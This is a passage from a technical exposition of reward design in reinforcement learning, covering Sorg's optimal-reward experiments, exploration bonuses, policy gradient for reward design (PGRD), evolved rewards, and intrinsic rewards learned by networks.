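Game programmers have used such scores since Claude Shannon's work on computer chess in 1950. A program that cannot search to the end of the game estimates how good the last position on each line is, for example by counting pieces. Sorg calls this estimate a leaf-evaluation heuristic because the last states are the leaves of the search tree. Let L(s) be the leaf score of state s. If the designer uses L as the potential instead, every plan's return differs from its leaf-scored return by L(s₀), where s₀ is the current state. This difference is the same for all plans, so the planners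 Sorg studied make the same choices either way.

The equivalence also shows that shaping would not stop the chess program from taking a queen offered as bait. Suppose the designer turns the capture bonus into a potential that is positive once the opponent's queen is gone and zero when the game is over. If the program is checkmated after the capture, the final shaping reward cancels the bonus. But that reward comes beyond the program's planning depth, so the program still takes the queen.

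### Two paths to the same state

Some internal rewards have effects that no potential-based shaping reward can reproduce. Sorg proves this with two paths from state s₁ to state s₃, one through s₂ and the other through s₄, with the same two actions. Suppose the objective return of both paths is zero. Shaping with a potential L adds γ²L(s₃) − L(s₁) to each, so their returns are always equal. An unrestricted reward can give them different returns, for example by penalizing the move into s₄.

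Any leaf score has an equivalent reward, so a designer who can choose any reward gains nothing by also searching for a leaf score.

Unrestricted rewards have an advantage only if the planner makes errors inside the tree, before it reaches the last states. If a planner considers every possible outcome to depth d and its model is correct, its only error is ignoring what happens afterwards. Using V* as the leaf score supplies the missing value and makes this planner optimal, so no other reward can do better.

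Practical planners do make such errors, because they cannot consider every outcome. Sorg tested two of them:

- **Sparse Sampling** draws a few random next states for each action instead of considering all of them. Its estimates are noisy, and taking the maximum of noisy estimates gives a result that is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the larger of the two averages 0.5.
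- **UCT** draws complete paths from the current state and favours actions that have done well so far. It estimates an action's value by averaging all the paths that used it, including early ones that continued badly. Suppose a state has one action worth 1 and three worth 0. After UCT has tried each once, the average return from that state is 0.25, though an agent that acted well there would get 1.

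When UCT chooses actions in its simulated paths, it adds a bonus for those it has tried less often. Sorg points out that this bonus is not a reward, because it affects only what the planner simulates and does not directly affect the final choice of action.

### The marble maze

Sorg first compared the two kinds of reward in a marble maze, a 5-by-5 grid with eight pits. The results appear in Sorg's dissertation and in a 2011 conference paper by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. The agent starts in one corner and gets an objective reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. Reaching that corner or falling into a pit sends it back to the start. A move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to one side or the other.

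The situation in the two-path proof occurs in the maze. Suppose one of two equally long routes to a cell passes beside a pit, and each move beside the pit has a 10 per cent chance of ending in it. A Sparse Sampling planner that draws two outcomes per action misses this danger 81 per cent of the time, and the two routes then look equally good. A leaf score cannot distinguish them because they end in the same cell, but a reward that penalizes moves beside the pit can.

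A gradient method adjusted the rewards while the agents acted. It could set a separate number for each combination of state, action and next state when rewards were unrestricted, but only one potential per state for shaping. Sorg also tested the exact V* as a potential, along with potentials learned by Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that estimates returns from experience.

With Sparse Sampling, the unrestricted rewards beat the learned potentials at every depth tested and led to nearly optimal behaviour. With V* as the leaf score, an agent planning to depth 1 did better than one planning to depth 3, because the score was already perfect and deeper planning only added sampling errors.

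Sorg tested UCT in a version of the maze where moves never fail, which removes the noise and leaves the error from averaging in bad early paths. The unrestricted rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth up to 15. The agent with tuned potentials did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. At depth 5, the tuned potentials did better than V*, so even the best leaf score depends on the planner.

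A weakness of the maze tests is that the unrestricted rewards had roughly 300 adjustable numbers that could matter, while the potentials had 25. A reward table that covers every state and action can also store a complete policy, which would leave little for the planner to compute. The results show what unrestricted rewards can achieve in a small world, but not that they make better use of the same information than potentials do.

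### Othello at three depths

Othello is a fairer test. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and turning over lines of the opponent's discs. The player with more discs at the end wins. The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for a table.

Sorg gave both kinds of reward the same 64 features, one for each square. A feature is 1 if its square has a black disc, −1 if it has a white one and 0 if it is empty. The unrestricted reward adds the weighted sum of the features after every move, while the shaping reward adds only the change in that sum from one position to the next.

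Suppose black takes a corner on the second move of a 16-move plan. A disc in the corner can never be turned over. With shaping, the corner's weight counts once, because only the final position matters. The unrestricted reward uses the same information but depends on the path. It counts the corner's weight 15 times, so the agent prefers to take the corner early.

A win earned an objective reward of 1 and a draw 0.5. The learning agent played black with UCT and 100 simulated paths per move. Its opponent played white with the same method and depth, but always used the objective reward. Sorg also tested leaf scores learned by Sarsa, both during these games and in a million games of self-play.

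The results differed with planning depth:

- **Depth 2.** The unrestricted rewards did no better than the leaf scores. With such short paths, UCT makes few errors inside the tree.
- **Depth 16.** The unrestricted reward clearly beat every leaf score.
- **Depth 32.** There was no significant difference between the best unrestricted reward and the best leaf score.

Each depth had a different opponent, so the scores are not directly comparable across depths. Sorg also tested the depth-16 agent with its unrestricted reward against the depth-2 opponent. That agent averaged about 0.94 points per game, compared with 0.88 for the depth-2 agent with the self-play leaf score.

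Sorg suggests that at depth 32, 100 paths are so few that neither kind of reward can correct the errors. More paths or more detailed board features might restore the advantage of unrestricted rewards, but Sorg didn't test this. The advantage therefore appears when the errors inside the tree are large enough to matter but a reward can still correct them.

At depths 16 and 32, the leaf scores that Sarsa learned during the games improved at first and then got worse. Sorg attributes this to Sarsa trying to estimate the true value of each position, regardless of how the planner will use the estimate. The gradient method adjusts the weights according to the planner's results, and its agents improved steadily. The best leaf score at depth 32 still came from Sarsa, after about 15,000 games, before its scores got worse.

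### Rewarding the agent for what it could learn

Shaping usually draws on what the designer knows about the environment. Exploration bonuses draw on what the agent does not yet know.

A learning agent has to choose between actions it knows to be good and actions that might turn out better. In principle, Bayesian planning solves this problem exactly. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in, and updates it after every observation to get a posterior belief. When it plans, it considers how each action would change this belief and what it could do with the new knowledge.

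Suppose an agent has two pulls and can choose between two slot machines for each. One pays out 52 per cent of the time. The other's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so it averages 50 per cent. Pulling the known machine twice brings 1.04 payouts on average. But if the agent tries the unknown machine first and it pays out, its estimated payout rate rises to two thirds, and the agent can stay with it. If it doesn't pay out, the agent can switch to the known machine. This plan brings an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.52, or about 1.09 payouts.

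The calculation is easy here because the agent's belief depends only on how often each machine has paid out and how often it has not. In larger environments, the number of possible beliefs is often enormous or infinite, and the agent may never hold the same belief twice. Exact planning then takes too much computation. Agents therefore often average all the environments they consider possible, weighted by their current belief, and plan as if this average were the true environment. They still update their beliefs after each real step, but they plan as if they will learn nothing more. With this shortcut, the agent at the slot machines compares 52 with 50 and never tries the unknown machine.

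In *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis add a bonus to make up for what the shortcut ignores:

bonus(s, a) = β_R·σ_R + β_T·√(Σ σ²_T(s′))

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the reward for action a in state s. Each σ²_T(s′) is the variance of its belief about the probability of reaching s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The weights β_R and β_T set the size of the bonus. The bonus is called variance-based, although it is proportional to the standard deviation. For the unknown slot machine, σ_R is 0.29, so any β_R above 0.07 makes the agent try it.

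The bonus measures the agent's ignorance, not the randomness of the environment. The agent earns no bonus for tossing a coin it knows to be fair, even though each toss is unpredictable. As the agent gains experience, the bonus shrinks and the agent returns to maximising the objective reward.

The prior determines how fast the bonus shrinks. If the agent knows that each action's effect never varies, trying an action once removes its bonus. It can also remove the bonus for other actions if the prior connects them. If the prior treats every action in every state as a separate unknown, the bonus falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried in that state. Earlier researchers had proposed a bonus of this form without deriving it from Bayesian planning. Sorg concludes that their bonus can also be seen as a way to mitigate a planning limit.

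### What the sample bound promises

Sorg proves that, with a large enough bonus, there is a high probability that the agent's policy is within a chosen small margin of optimal on all but a limited number of steps. This limit is proportional to the total number of tries needed to make the bonus small for every action in every state. It grows only polynomially as the margin shrinks or the discount factor approaches 1.

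The proof depends on optimism, meaning that the agent overestimates the value of every action. A bonus of many standard deviations makes this very likely, because by Chebyshev's inequality a quantity lies more than ten standard deviations from its mean at most 1 per cent of the time, whatever its distribution. When the agent takes the action that looks best, it either does well or learns that the action is worse than it looked, and the bonus for that action falls. Each mistake reduces the agent's uncertainty, so the number of mistakes is limited.

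The theorem assumes that the true environment comes from the agent's prior, and that the agent can find the best policy for its averaged model. It therefore covers an agent whose only limit is that it cannot plan with changing beliefs. It would not cover the bird with a planning depth of 3.

The standard for good behaviour also starts from the agent's current state, however it got there. An agent that falls into a pit and dies has no choices left, so by this standard it makes no further mistakes. In an environment with fatal errors, an agent can therefore satisfy the theorem and still get a very low objective return.

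### The chain and the wumpus

Sorg tested the bonus in two environments. The first is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent forward and earns a reward of 1 at the far end, and the other returns it to the start and earns 0.2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and gets the effect of the other action. Scores are rewards multiplied by 10. An agent that knows the chain always goes forward and averages 3,677 points in 1,000 steps.

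The second is Hunt the Wumpus, based on an old computer game. A monster called the wumpus hides in a dark 4-by-4 cave, and each cell contains a deep pit with a prior probability of 0.2. The agent smells a stench next to the wumpus and feels a breeze next to a pit, but it cannot tell which direction either comes from. It has one arrow. The reward is 1 for killing the wumpus and -0.01 for every other step, and the game ends if the agent misses or dies. The cave is new in every game, so the agent cannot learn from its death.

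All the agents in the table had the same prior and updated it correctly. Sorg chose the best weight for each bonus separately. The chain results are for the prior that treats every action in every state as a separate unknown, and each figure is an average over 500 runs.

| Bonus | Chain, points in 1,000 steps | Wumpus, points per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| Proportional to 1/n | 3,430 | 0.293 |
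| Proportional to 1/√n | 3,462 | 0.291 |
| Variance-based | 3,465 | 0.508 |

In the chain, the variance-based bonus recovered about 65 per cent of the points that the agent lost by not knowing the environment. The bonus based on 1/√n did equally well, within standard errors of 20 to 50 points, as the theory predicts for a prior without connections. When the prior contained a single unknown, the probability of slipping, the agent earned 3,642 points without a bonus, and adding one made no noticeable difference.

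In the cave, the variance-based bonus nearly doubled the score, while count-based bonuses hardly helped. A count-based bonus rewards turning around in a new cell as if it were an untried action, although the agent knows exactly what turning does. When such a bonus had a large weight, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions like turning in circles. The variance-based bonus is zero for turning and positive for entering a cell that might contain a pit.

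The objective reward still discourages the agent from taking bad risks. Sorg describes a position with three unexplored cells, two that each have a 31 per cent chance of containing a pit and one with an 86 per cent chance. The bonus encourages the agent to explore, but the risk of a pit lowers the value of each cell, so the agent chooses one of the two safer cells. Its play is imperfect because it sometimes keeps looking for pits after it has found the wumpus.

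Sorg also tested BOSS, which has a similar theorem but uses no bonus. It samples several possible environments from the agent's belief and plans as if the agent could choose which of them is real. In the cave, the agent turned and fired its arrow at once, because in one of the sampled caves the wumpus was in front of it. It scored 0.183, less than the agent with no exploration method.

Optimism on the scale that Sorg's own theorem requires would have been no better. The best weight β_T in the cave was 0.24. The theorem prescribes

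β_T = γ·S/((1 − γ)·√ρ)

where S is the number of states and ρ is a small probability of error that the designer allows. The cave has 258 states and four actions. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 90 per cent confidence, a rough calculation gives a weight of about 45 million. An agent with this weight would ignore both the wumpus and its own death whenever there was something left to learn.

The prescribed weight is so large because the theorem must hold for every prior and its proof allows for the worst case at each step. Sorg reports that the best weight is generally much smaller. The useful reward feature came from the theory, but Sorg chose its weight by testing 45 values in the cave and keeping the one with the highest objective return.

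## Searching for a reward by trial and by gradient

The bonus in the wumpus cave had a single weight, so Sorg could choose it by testing 45 values. Searching over rewards with more adjustable numbers takes far more work. In fish-or-bait, 39 values for each of three numbers gave 59,319 candidates. Simulating one long life per candidate would take about 3 billion steps, and 200 lives per candidate would take about 600 billion.

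Testing many lifetimes takes no extra computation, because one long life also gives the result for every shorter lifetime. Extra reward features, however, add much more. Four numbers on the same grid would give 2.3 million rewards to test, and ten would give about 8 million billion.

Sorg points out two other weaknesses of exhaustive search. It tests every reward on a new agent, so it discards what earlier agents learned. It also doesn't use what the designer knows about how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Genetic programming reduces the number of rewards to test, while gradient methods also use the agent's structure.

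### Evolving a reward

Genetic programming searches for a good program by imitating evolution. It scores a population of random programs, then makes the next generation by copying, altering and combining the best scorers. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to find rewards for the hungry-thirsty grid. Each program took facts about the agent's situation and returned a number, the internal reward. Its score was the fitness that agents with this reward achieved across many placements of the food and water.

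When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, the best evolved reward did better than the best one Singh and colleagues found by exhaustive search. Niekum attributes this to evolution being able to use any numbers, not just those on a grid. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the search was slower for about ten generations but ended with a slightly better reward. Niekum then added two or four irrelevant inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4. These slowed the search only a little, whereas each extra input to an exhaustive search would multiply the number of candidates.

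Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, suggest that searching for a reward might be especially useful when an agent may face any of several environments, when the environment changes, or when the agent has a short life. According to a note by the bibliographer William Langdon, the gains in their experiments were statistically significant but seemed slight when the environment stayed the same, and were larger when it changed or when the agents were short-lived.

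Evolutionary search still has to run whole agent lifetimes to score each candidate reward. Recent methods reduce this computation by rejecting weak candidates early. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, first checks whether a candidate ranks possible paths in the same order as a few simple rules do. The check takes minutes per generation, and only the candidates that do well go on to tests that need more computation.

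A guided search should also beat random guessing with the same compute. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) compared the two on school mathematics problems, training one policy for each candidate reward. Random search found a reward slightly better than rewarding only correct answers, but its final policy scored 2.7% below the one from the guided search. The guided search did as well with 28 trained policies as with 56.

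### Reward weights as policy parameters

In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which improves a reward while the agent is using it. PGRD adjusts the weights of the reward features after every step, so it does not need a new agent lifetime to test each candidate reward. The tests in the marble maze and Othello used versions of PGRD.

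An ordinary policy gradient method adjusts the parameters of a policy, such as a score for each action in each state. It estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the average reward, then moves each parameter a little in the direction that raises the average. PGRD applies this method to a planner, which is a fixed procedure for turning a reward into actions. Because the procedure is fixed, the reward weights determine the policy and can serve as its parameters.

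Suppose the internal reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁·f₁(s, a) + w₂·f₂(s, a) + …

The agent plans to depth d and gets a value Q_d(s, a) for each action. It then chooses action a with probability

μ(a) = e^(τ·Q_d(s, a)) / Σ e^(τ·Q_d(s, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. This is called a softmax policy. The number τ (tau) controls how strongly the agent favours the best action. At Sorg's setting of τ = 100, an action whose value is 0.01 higher is 2.7 times as likely.

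The softmax is needed because a planner that always took the best action would usually behave the same after a small change in the weights, and would occasionally switch actions abruptly. The gradient would be zero almost everywhere and give no direction for adjusting the weights. With a softmax, a small change in the action values slightly changes the probability of each action.

Let J be the objective return, which here is the average objective reward per step over an endless run. By the chain rule, its gradient is a product of two gradients:

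(change in J with weights) = (change in J with policy) × (change in policy with weights)

The agent estimates the first gradient from experience, using an existing policy gradient method called OLPOMDP. It can calculate the second from its own planning. For a softmax policy, the proportional change in the probability of action a is

∇μ(a)/μ(a) = τ·[∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ μ(b)·∇Q_d(s, b)]

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of derivatives, one for each weight. Raising a weight makes an action more likely if it raises that action's value by more than the average increase across all actions, where each action counts in proportion to its probability.

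The remaining task is to find ∇Q_d. Sorg and colleagues adapted a result by Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári, which gives

∇Q_d(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ·Σ T(s′ | s, a)·∇Q_{d−1}(s′, b*), with ∇Q₀ = 0.

Here f(s, a) is the list of feature values and b* is the action that looks best in s′. The formula has the same form as the planning formula, so the agent can compute both while building a single search tree. Each derivative is the discounted amount of one feature that the agent expects to collect by following its plan. The extra time and memory grow in proportion to the number of weights.

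At each step, PGRD does the following:

1. It plans from the current state and computes Q_d and ∇Q_d for every action.
2. It chooses an action a by the softmax rule, takes it, and receives the objective reward r.
3. It updates a trace z, which has one number for each weight: z ← ξ·z + τ·[∇Q_d(s, a) − Σ μ(b)·∇Q_d(s, b)].
4. It updates the weights: w ← w + α·(r·z − λ·w).
5. It updates any records that the reward features use, such as when the agent last visited each place.

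The trace records which changes in the weights would have made the agent's recent actions more likely. The trace is necessary because the objective reward often comes several steps after the actions that earned it. The number ξ (xi), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. The learning rate is α, and λ (lambda) pulls the weights towards zero so they cannot grow without limit.

### One trip down the corridor

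The corridor with three cells and a charging dock shows how an update works. The first feature is 1 for docking, with weight w₁ = 1. The second is 1 for entering cell 3, and its weight w₂ starts at 0.01. The robot plans to depth 2, so it cannot see the dock from cell 1. Let γ = 0.99, τ = 100, ξ = 0.9, α = 0.0002 and λ = 0, and let the trace start at zero.

In cell 1, the plan that begins by going right enters cell 3 on its second step. Its value is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the derivative of this value with respect to w₂ is 0.99. For going left, both numbers are zero. The robot therefore goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.99)) = 0.729. If it does, the entry for w₂ in the trace becomes

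100 × (0.99 − 0.729 × 0.99) = 26.8

The objective reward for this step is 0, so the weights don't change yet. In cells 2 and 3 the robot can see the dock and is almost certain to go right. These choices add almost nothing to the trace, which fades to 26.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 21.7. When the robot docks, it receives an objective reward of 1, and the weight becomes

w₂ = 0.01 + 0.0002 × 21.7 = 0.0143

At the start of the next trip, the probability of going right is 81 per cent instead of 73.

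A single update can also move w₂ in the wrong direction. If the robot had bumped into the left wall once before going right, the trace would have been −30.9 at the dock and w₂ would have fallen to 0.0038. But direct trips are more common, and w₂ rises by about 0.0006 per trip when averaged over trips of every length. PGRD therefore needs many small updates to average out the noise.

### What the convergence proof covers

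Sorg proves that PGRD's weights converge, with probability 1, to points where the estimated gradient balances the pull of λ. Such a point is typically a local optimum, where no small change to the weights would improve the objective return. A very different set of weights might be much better.

The proof requires the model and the number of possible situations to be fixed and finite. The agent's long-run behaviour must not depend on where it started, which rules out environments with permanent traps. The learning rate must shrink over time, but slowly enough that its values sum to infinity, and λ must be positive. The estimated gradient is slightly biased because the trace fades, but the bias is small when ξ is close to 1.

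When two plans have the same value, a tiny change in the weights can switch the planner from one to the other, so the derivative does not exist. Sorg assumes that PGRD never reaches weights that produce such a tie. These weights make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights, and similar methods converge even without this assumption.

The experiments do not meet all these conditions. Sorg kept the learning rate constant and, instead of using a positive λ, limited the weights to between −1 and 1. In some tests the agent was also still learning its model. The proof therefore makes the results plausible but does not guarantee them.

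A guarantee of eventual convergence also does not limit how long convergence takes. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering cell 3 makes the planner with depth 3 step back and forth. With the softmax rule and τ = 100, this robot would dock only about once in 2,700 visits to cell 3. Each docking would lower the bonus by about 0.02, so PGRD would eventually correct the reward, but the first docking would take thousands of steps. Sorg acknowledges that PGRD has no systematic method of exploration. If the goal is beyond its planning depth and it starts with the objective reward, it finds the goal only by acting at random.

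### Foraging with 324 weights

Sorg and colleagues tested PGRD with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three corridors, as in the earlier experiment on planning depth. This time, moves failed one time in ten, and the bird received its reward as soon as it ate, so a planning depth of 7 was enough to see every worm. They compared birds that adapted their reward with birds that kept the objective reward.

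The first of two feature sets had 324 weights, one for each combination of what the bird could observe and do. It could produce any policy based on the bird's current observation. Searching these weights exhaustively would be hopeless, because even two values per weight would give about 3 × 10⁹⁷ candidates. The second set had only four weights, including one for how long ago the bird had visited a location.

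In the first test, the bird saw the whole grid and learned a correct model by counting. At every planning depth below 7, a bird whose reward was adapted performed much better than one with the same depth and a fixed reward. Both birds were learning the model, so better modelling does not explain the difference. At depth 7 there was no loss to recover, and adapting the reward made no difference.

With 324 weights, birds of every planning depth approached optimal performance within 5,000 steps. With four weights, birds with depths of 4 to 6 approached the optimum sooner, but those with depths below 4 levelled off at lower performance. A small set of well-chosen features was therefore faster to tune, but only for birds that could plan far enough ahead to use it.

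In the second test, the bird had a fixed model that left out the walls between the corridors. It used the 324 weights, which started near zero because starting with the objective reward led to very poor exploration. Birds of all planning depths eventually performed optimally, so the reward fully made up for the false model, but learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. Deeper planning slowed learning further because the weights had to correct more of the planner's mistakes.

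In the third test, the bird could see a worm only when they were in the same cell. Its model was built on the false assumption that the bird could see everything, so it predicted worms at the end of every corridor. With the objective reward, birds that planned ahead did worse than those with a planning depth of 1. With the four-weight reward, PGRD helped a little at depth 1 and a lot at greater depths. The 324-weight reward did poorly because it depended only on what the bird could currently see, not on where it had been.

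The last test used the acrobot, the simulated two-part arm. This time the agent was a planner with a perfect model, but it could not plan far enough ahead to find the best action. Its features included the height of the tip and the angles and speeds of the joints. PGRD improved the objective return at planning depths 1 and 7, and the adapted agent with depth 7 did best.

PGRD can improve a reward within one life, but Sorg and colleagues used many more lives to choose its settings. For each planning depth, they tested a range of learning rates with six values of ξ and reported the best combination. A designer whose agent has only one life would have to guess these settings, and the results do not show how much a bad guess would reduce the agent's performance.

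### A gradient through a whole lifetime

PGRD differentiates a planner. As *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out, PGRD does not work with agents that learn their behaviour from rewards, such as the Q-learner in fish-or-bait. A reward given to a learner on step 100 changes its table, which changes its actions and therefore everything it learns afterwards.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculated the gradient through this whole process. Their agent used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, with a softmax policy. After each life, their method worked backward through the record, calculating at each step how a small change in the reward would have changed the agent's table, its later choices and its total fitness. It then adjusted the reward slightly, and a new agent lived with the adjusted reward.

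The method did well in three small worlds:

- **Three rooms.** The agent had to find a fixed goal. After 25 adjustments to a random negative reward, the learned reward matched one based on the ideal shaping potential. Dabney and Barto point out that they did not need to solve the task first to find it.
- **Hungry-thirsty.** The search took more than 100 lives, but only minutes of computing. The resulting reward was almost as good as the one from exhaustive search. It was also almost as good as a simple handmade reward of 1 for having eaten and −0.1 otherwise.
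- **Boxes.** After 30 lives, the learned reward earned a total fitness of 13,833 in a test on 30 environments, compared with 13,374 for the reward from exhaustive search and 11,847 for a handmade one.

The search takes far fewer steps than an exhaustive one. If the lives in the hungry-thirsty search were as long as those in the final test, 100 of them would take 7 million steps, compared with 243 million for trying every reward once. It is less clear whether the search takes fewer steps than solving the task itself. In the three rooms, Dabney and Barto found the ideal potential with one run of 200,000 steps, while 25 lives of 70,000 steps would take 1.75 million.

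The boxes result also shows how a search can exploit the way the designer adds up the score. The learned reward made agents very quick to find food in some environments but left them unable to learn in others. The method maximised the total score, in which the gains outweighed the losses. A designer who wanted reliable performance in every environment would need to choose a different objective return.

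In the hungry-thirsty grid, an agent that never eats has zero fitness, and its record gives no direction for improvement. When this happened, Dabney and Barto changed the reward at random, mostly for the states and actions the agent had used most. They also found that gradients tended to become extremely large or vanish as they passed back through many steps, and that harder worlds had more local optima. PGRD's trace covers a shorter stretch of experience and avoids the long backward calculation, but PGRD can't learn from a life without objective reward either.

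### Why not search for a policy?

The main objection to all these methods is that a designer who can simulate thousands of lives could use the simulations to search for a good policy directly. The designer cares about behaviour, and a reward affects behaviour only through the agent's learning or planning, so searching for a reward seems to add an unnecessary step.

Sorg first replies that the extra step rules out no policies, because a suitable reward can make a planner follow any policy. A designer who searches a large enough set of rewards therefore loses nothing in principle, but this is no reason to prefer rewards.

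The second reply does include a reason. A policy specifies what to do in each situation, so it may be useless if the walls move. If the agent instead has a reward that specifies what is worth reaching, its planner can use a model of the new environment to work out how to reach it. Sorg therefore expects rewards to transfer between environments better than policies or value estimates do. But the agent has to plan or learn before a reward has any effect, while a policy works immediately.

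Sorg's dissertation supports this reply with evidence from only the dark room and the windy world, and one set of weights worked well in both. *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents* develops the idea for agents that face a sequence of tasks and reuse rewards that worked well on earlier ones.

The tests of PGRD provide more direct evidence. With a planning depth of 1, the value of an action is just its immediate reward, so the agent ignores its model and the weights score the actions directly. PGRD then becomes OLPOMDP, an ordinary policy search method. Comparing depth 1 with greater depths therefore compares policy search with reward search, with the same features and number of steps.

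| Test | Better method |
|---|---|
| Foraging, correct model | Reward search, at every greater depth |
| Foraging, model without walls | Policy search, which learned faster but reached the same level |
| Foraging, hidden food | Reward search, with the four-weight reward |
| Acrobot, perfect model | Reward search, at depth 7 |

The planner is useful when its model contains knowledge that a policy search would have to discover by trial. A bird that can work out the way to a visible worm needs a reward to guide it only when the worm is too far away. When the model is badly wrong, the search has to undo the planner's mistakes, and the designer does better without the planner. The hidden-food test is an exception, because the model was wrong about the worms but right about the walls and the effects of moving.

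This comparison counts steps of experience and ignores computing time. An agent with a planning depth of 7 does much more computing per step than one with a depth of 1. The deeper planner is the better choice if experience is scarce, as it is for a robot in the real world. In a fast simulator, the simpler agent could take many more steps in the same computing time.

### Paying for the search

Bratman and colleagues took computing time into account by making the search for a reward part of the agent. Its inner agent plans with the current internal reward. Its outer agent, which they call the critic-agent, chooses that reward and tries to maximise the objective reward. The search for a policy is therefore nested inside the search for a reward, and the computing time for each decision covers both.

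Strong mitigation then means that

max J(nested agent) > max J(ordinary agent)

where each maximum covers only the settings that fit within the computing budget for each decision. The ordinary agent plans with the objective reward.

The outer agent can use PGRD, or it can choose from a fixed list of rewards. In one experiment, the list had 125 rewards, made from five values for each of three weights. This is like choosing between slot machines, except that a reward's effects may take time to appear and may continue after the agent switches to another. An algorithm called AtEase therefore keeps each reward for a while before evaluating it. Bratman and colleagues show that, if each reward's average result settles in finite time, the nested agent will very probably come close to the performance of the best reward on the list. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the settling time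 and the required accuracy.

Besides the bird's three corridors, Bratman and colleagues used three other worlds, where the agents planned by sampling paths. The table shows the budgets per decision at which the nested agent did better.

| World | Agent starts with a model | Agent learns its model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging with pits | Below about 8 ms | At every budget tested |
| Foraging with dark rooms | Below about 2 ms | At every budget tested |
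| Taxi | Below about 4 ms | Nested agent did poorly |

The ordinary agents that learned their own models explored only through random actions. The adapted rewards encouraged the nested agents to explore persistently, so they learned their models faster. This explains at least part of the nested agents' advantage at every budget. A better exploration method for the ordinary agents might have reduced that advantage.

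In the taxi world, the agent had to pick up a passenger and drive to the right destination. No single reward on the list helped much, so AtEase did badly. A second outer agent used Q-learning to choose among 36 rewards, such as one for reaching a particular cell, depending on the situation. In effect, it set a series of subgoals that the inner agent could reach with little planning. This failed when the inner agent was still learning its model, possibly because the same reward led to different behaviour as the model changed.

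Bratman and colleagues compared 20 combinations of planning depth and number of sampled paths in Othello, on boards of two sizes. The nested agents also played better here than the ordinary ones for the same time per move, and they were less sensitive to which combination was used.

These results partly answer the objection by showing that improving the reward can be a better use of a limited computing budget than planning more deeply with the objective reward. But the ordinary agents were all planners, so the experiments don't show whether a direct search for a policy would have used the same budget better. The budget also excludes the work of choosing the features and PGRD's learning rate.

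A designer can also justify a long search by using its result many times. Bratman and colleagues point out that even weak mitigation, which ignores the computation used in the search, may be worthwhile if that computation is spread over extended use. For example, trying every hungry-thirsty reward once takes 3,240 lives. If 100,000 agents then used the best reward, the search would amount to about 3 per cent of a life per agent. The amount per agent would be this low only if the same reward continued to suit all of them.

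## Rewards learned by networks or written by language models

The rewards in the last section had at most a few hundred adjustable weights, most of them on features the designer had chosen. A neural network can instead compute a reward directly from a screen image, and a language model can write one as a program. Either way, the reward search set is far too large to test exhaustively, so researchers train the network by following a gradient and improve the program by showing the language model how earlier versions performed.

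### A gradient through the learner's update

PGRD works only with agents that plan. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh, 2018) extended the approach to agents that learn a policy. Their method traces how the reward changes the policy through one learning update.

Their agent has two sets of adjustable numbers. The policy depends on θ (theta), and the learned part of the reward depends on η (eta). The internal reward is r + λ·r_η(s, a), where r is the objective reward and λ sets the weight of the learned part. Each round has two steps:

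Inner step: θ′ = θ + α·∇_θ J_int(θ, η)

Outer step: η′ = η + β·∇_η J(θ′)

J_int is the expected internal return, J is the expected objective return, and α and β are step sizes. The inner step is an ordinary policy gradient update. The outer step changes the reward in the direction that would have made the updated policy better by the designer's standard. Since η affects J only through θ′, the chain rule gives

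∇_η J(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J(θ′) × ∇_η θ′

The agent estimates the first factor from experience. The second is the effect of the reward on the inner step. For an action a_t taken in state s_t, it is

∇_η θ′ = α·λ·∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t) × Σ γ^(i−t)·∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability of the action and the sum runs over step t and all later steps of the episode.

Consider a robot at a fork. Going right leads to a dock and an objective reward of 1, and going left leads to nothing. The robot goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). To keep the example simple, let the internal reward be only the learned part, which is η for going right and 0 for going left. The expected internal reward is pη, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p)η. The inner step is therefore

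θ′ = θ + α·p(1 − p)·η

Let p′ be the probability of going right after this step. The outer gradient is α·p(1 − p) × p′(1 − p′). If θ and η start at 0 and α = 1, both probabilities are 0.5 and the gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. An outer step with β = 8 raises η to 0.5. The next inner step raises θ to 0.125, so the robot goes right 53 per cent of the time.

If the robot had started by going right only 1 per cent of the time, the outer gradient would have been more than 600 times smaller. Like PGRD, this method is poor at finding a reward for behaviour that the agent almost never tries.

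Zheng, Oh and Singh added a learned reward to A2C, a standard policy gradient learner, on 15 Atari games. The learned reward improved the final score on every game, and by more than 10 per cent on nine. However, they tried 24 settings of the new method on each game and reported the best, while A2C kept its default settings.

A second, fairer test used five simulated robot bodies with no tuning for each body. The objective reward arrived only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved results for four bodies and made them worse for the fifth. The researchers also trained policies on the learned reward alone. For three bodies, these policies did about as well as policies trained on both rewards. They did better for one of the other bodies and worse for the last. The network had therefore turned a delayed signal into useful feedback at every step.

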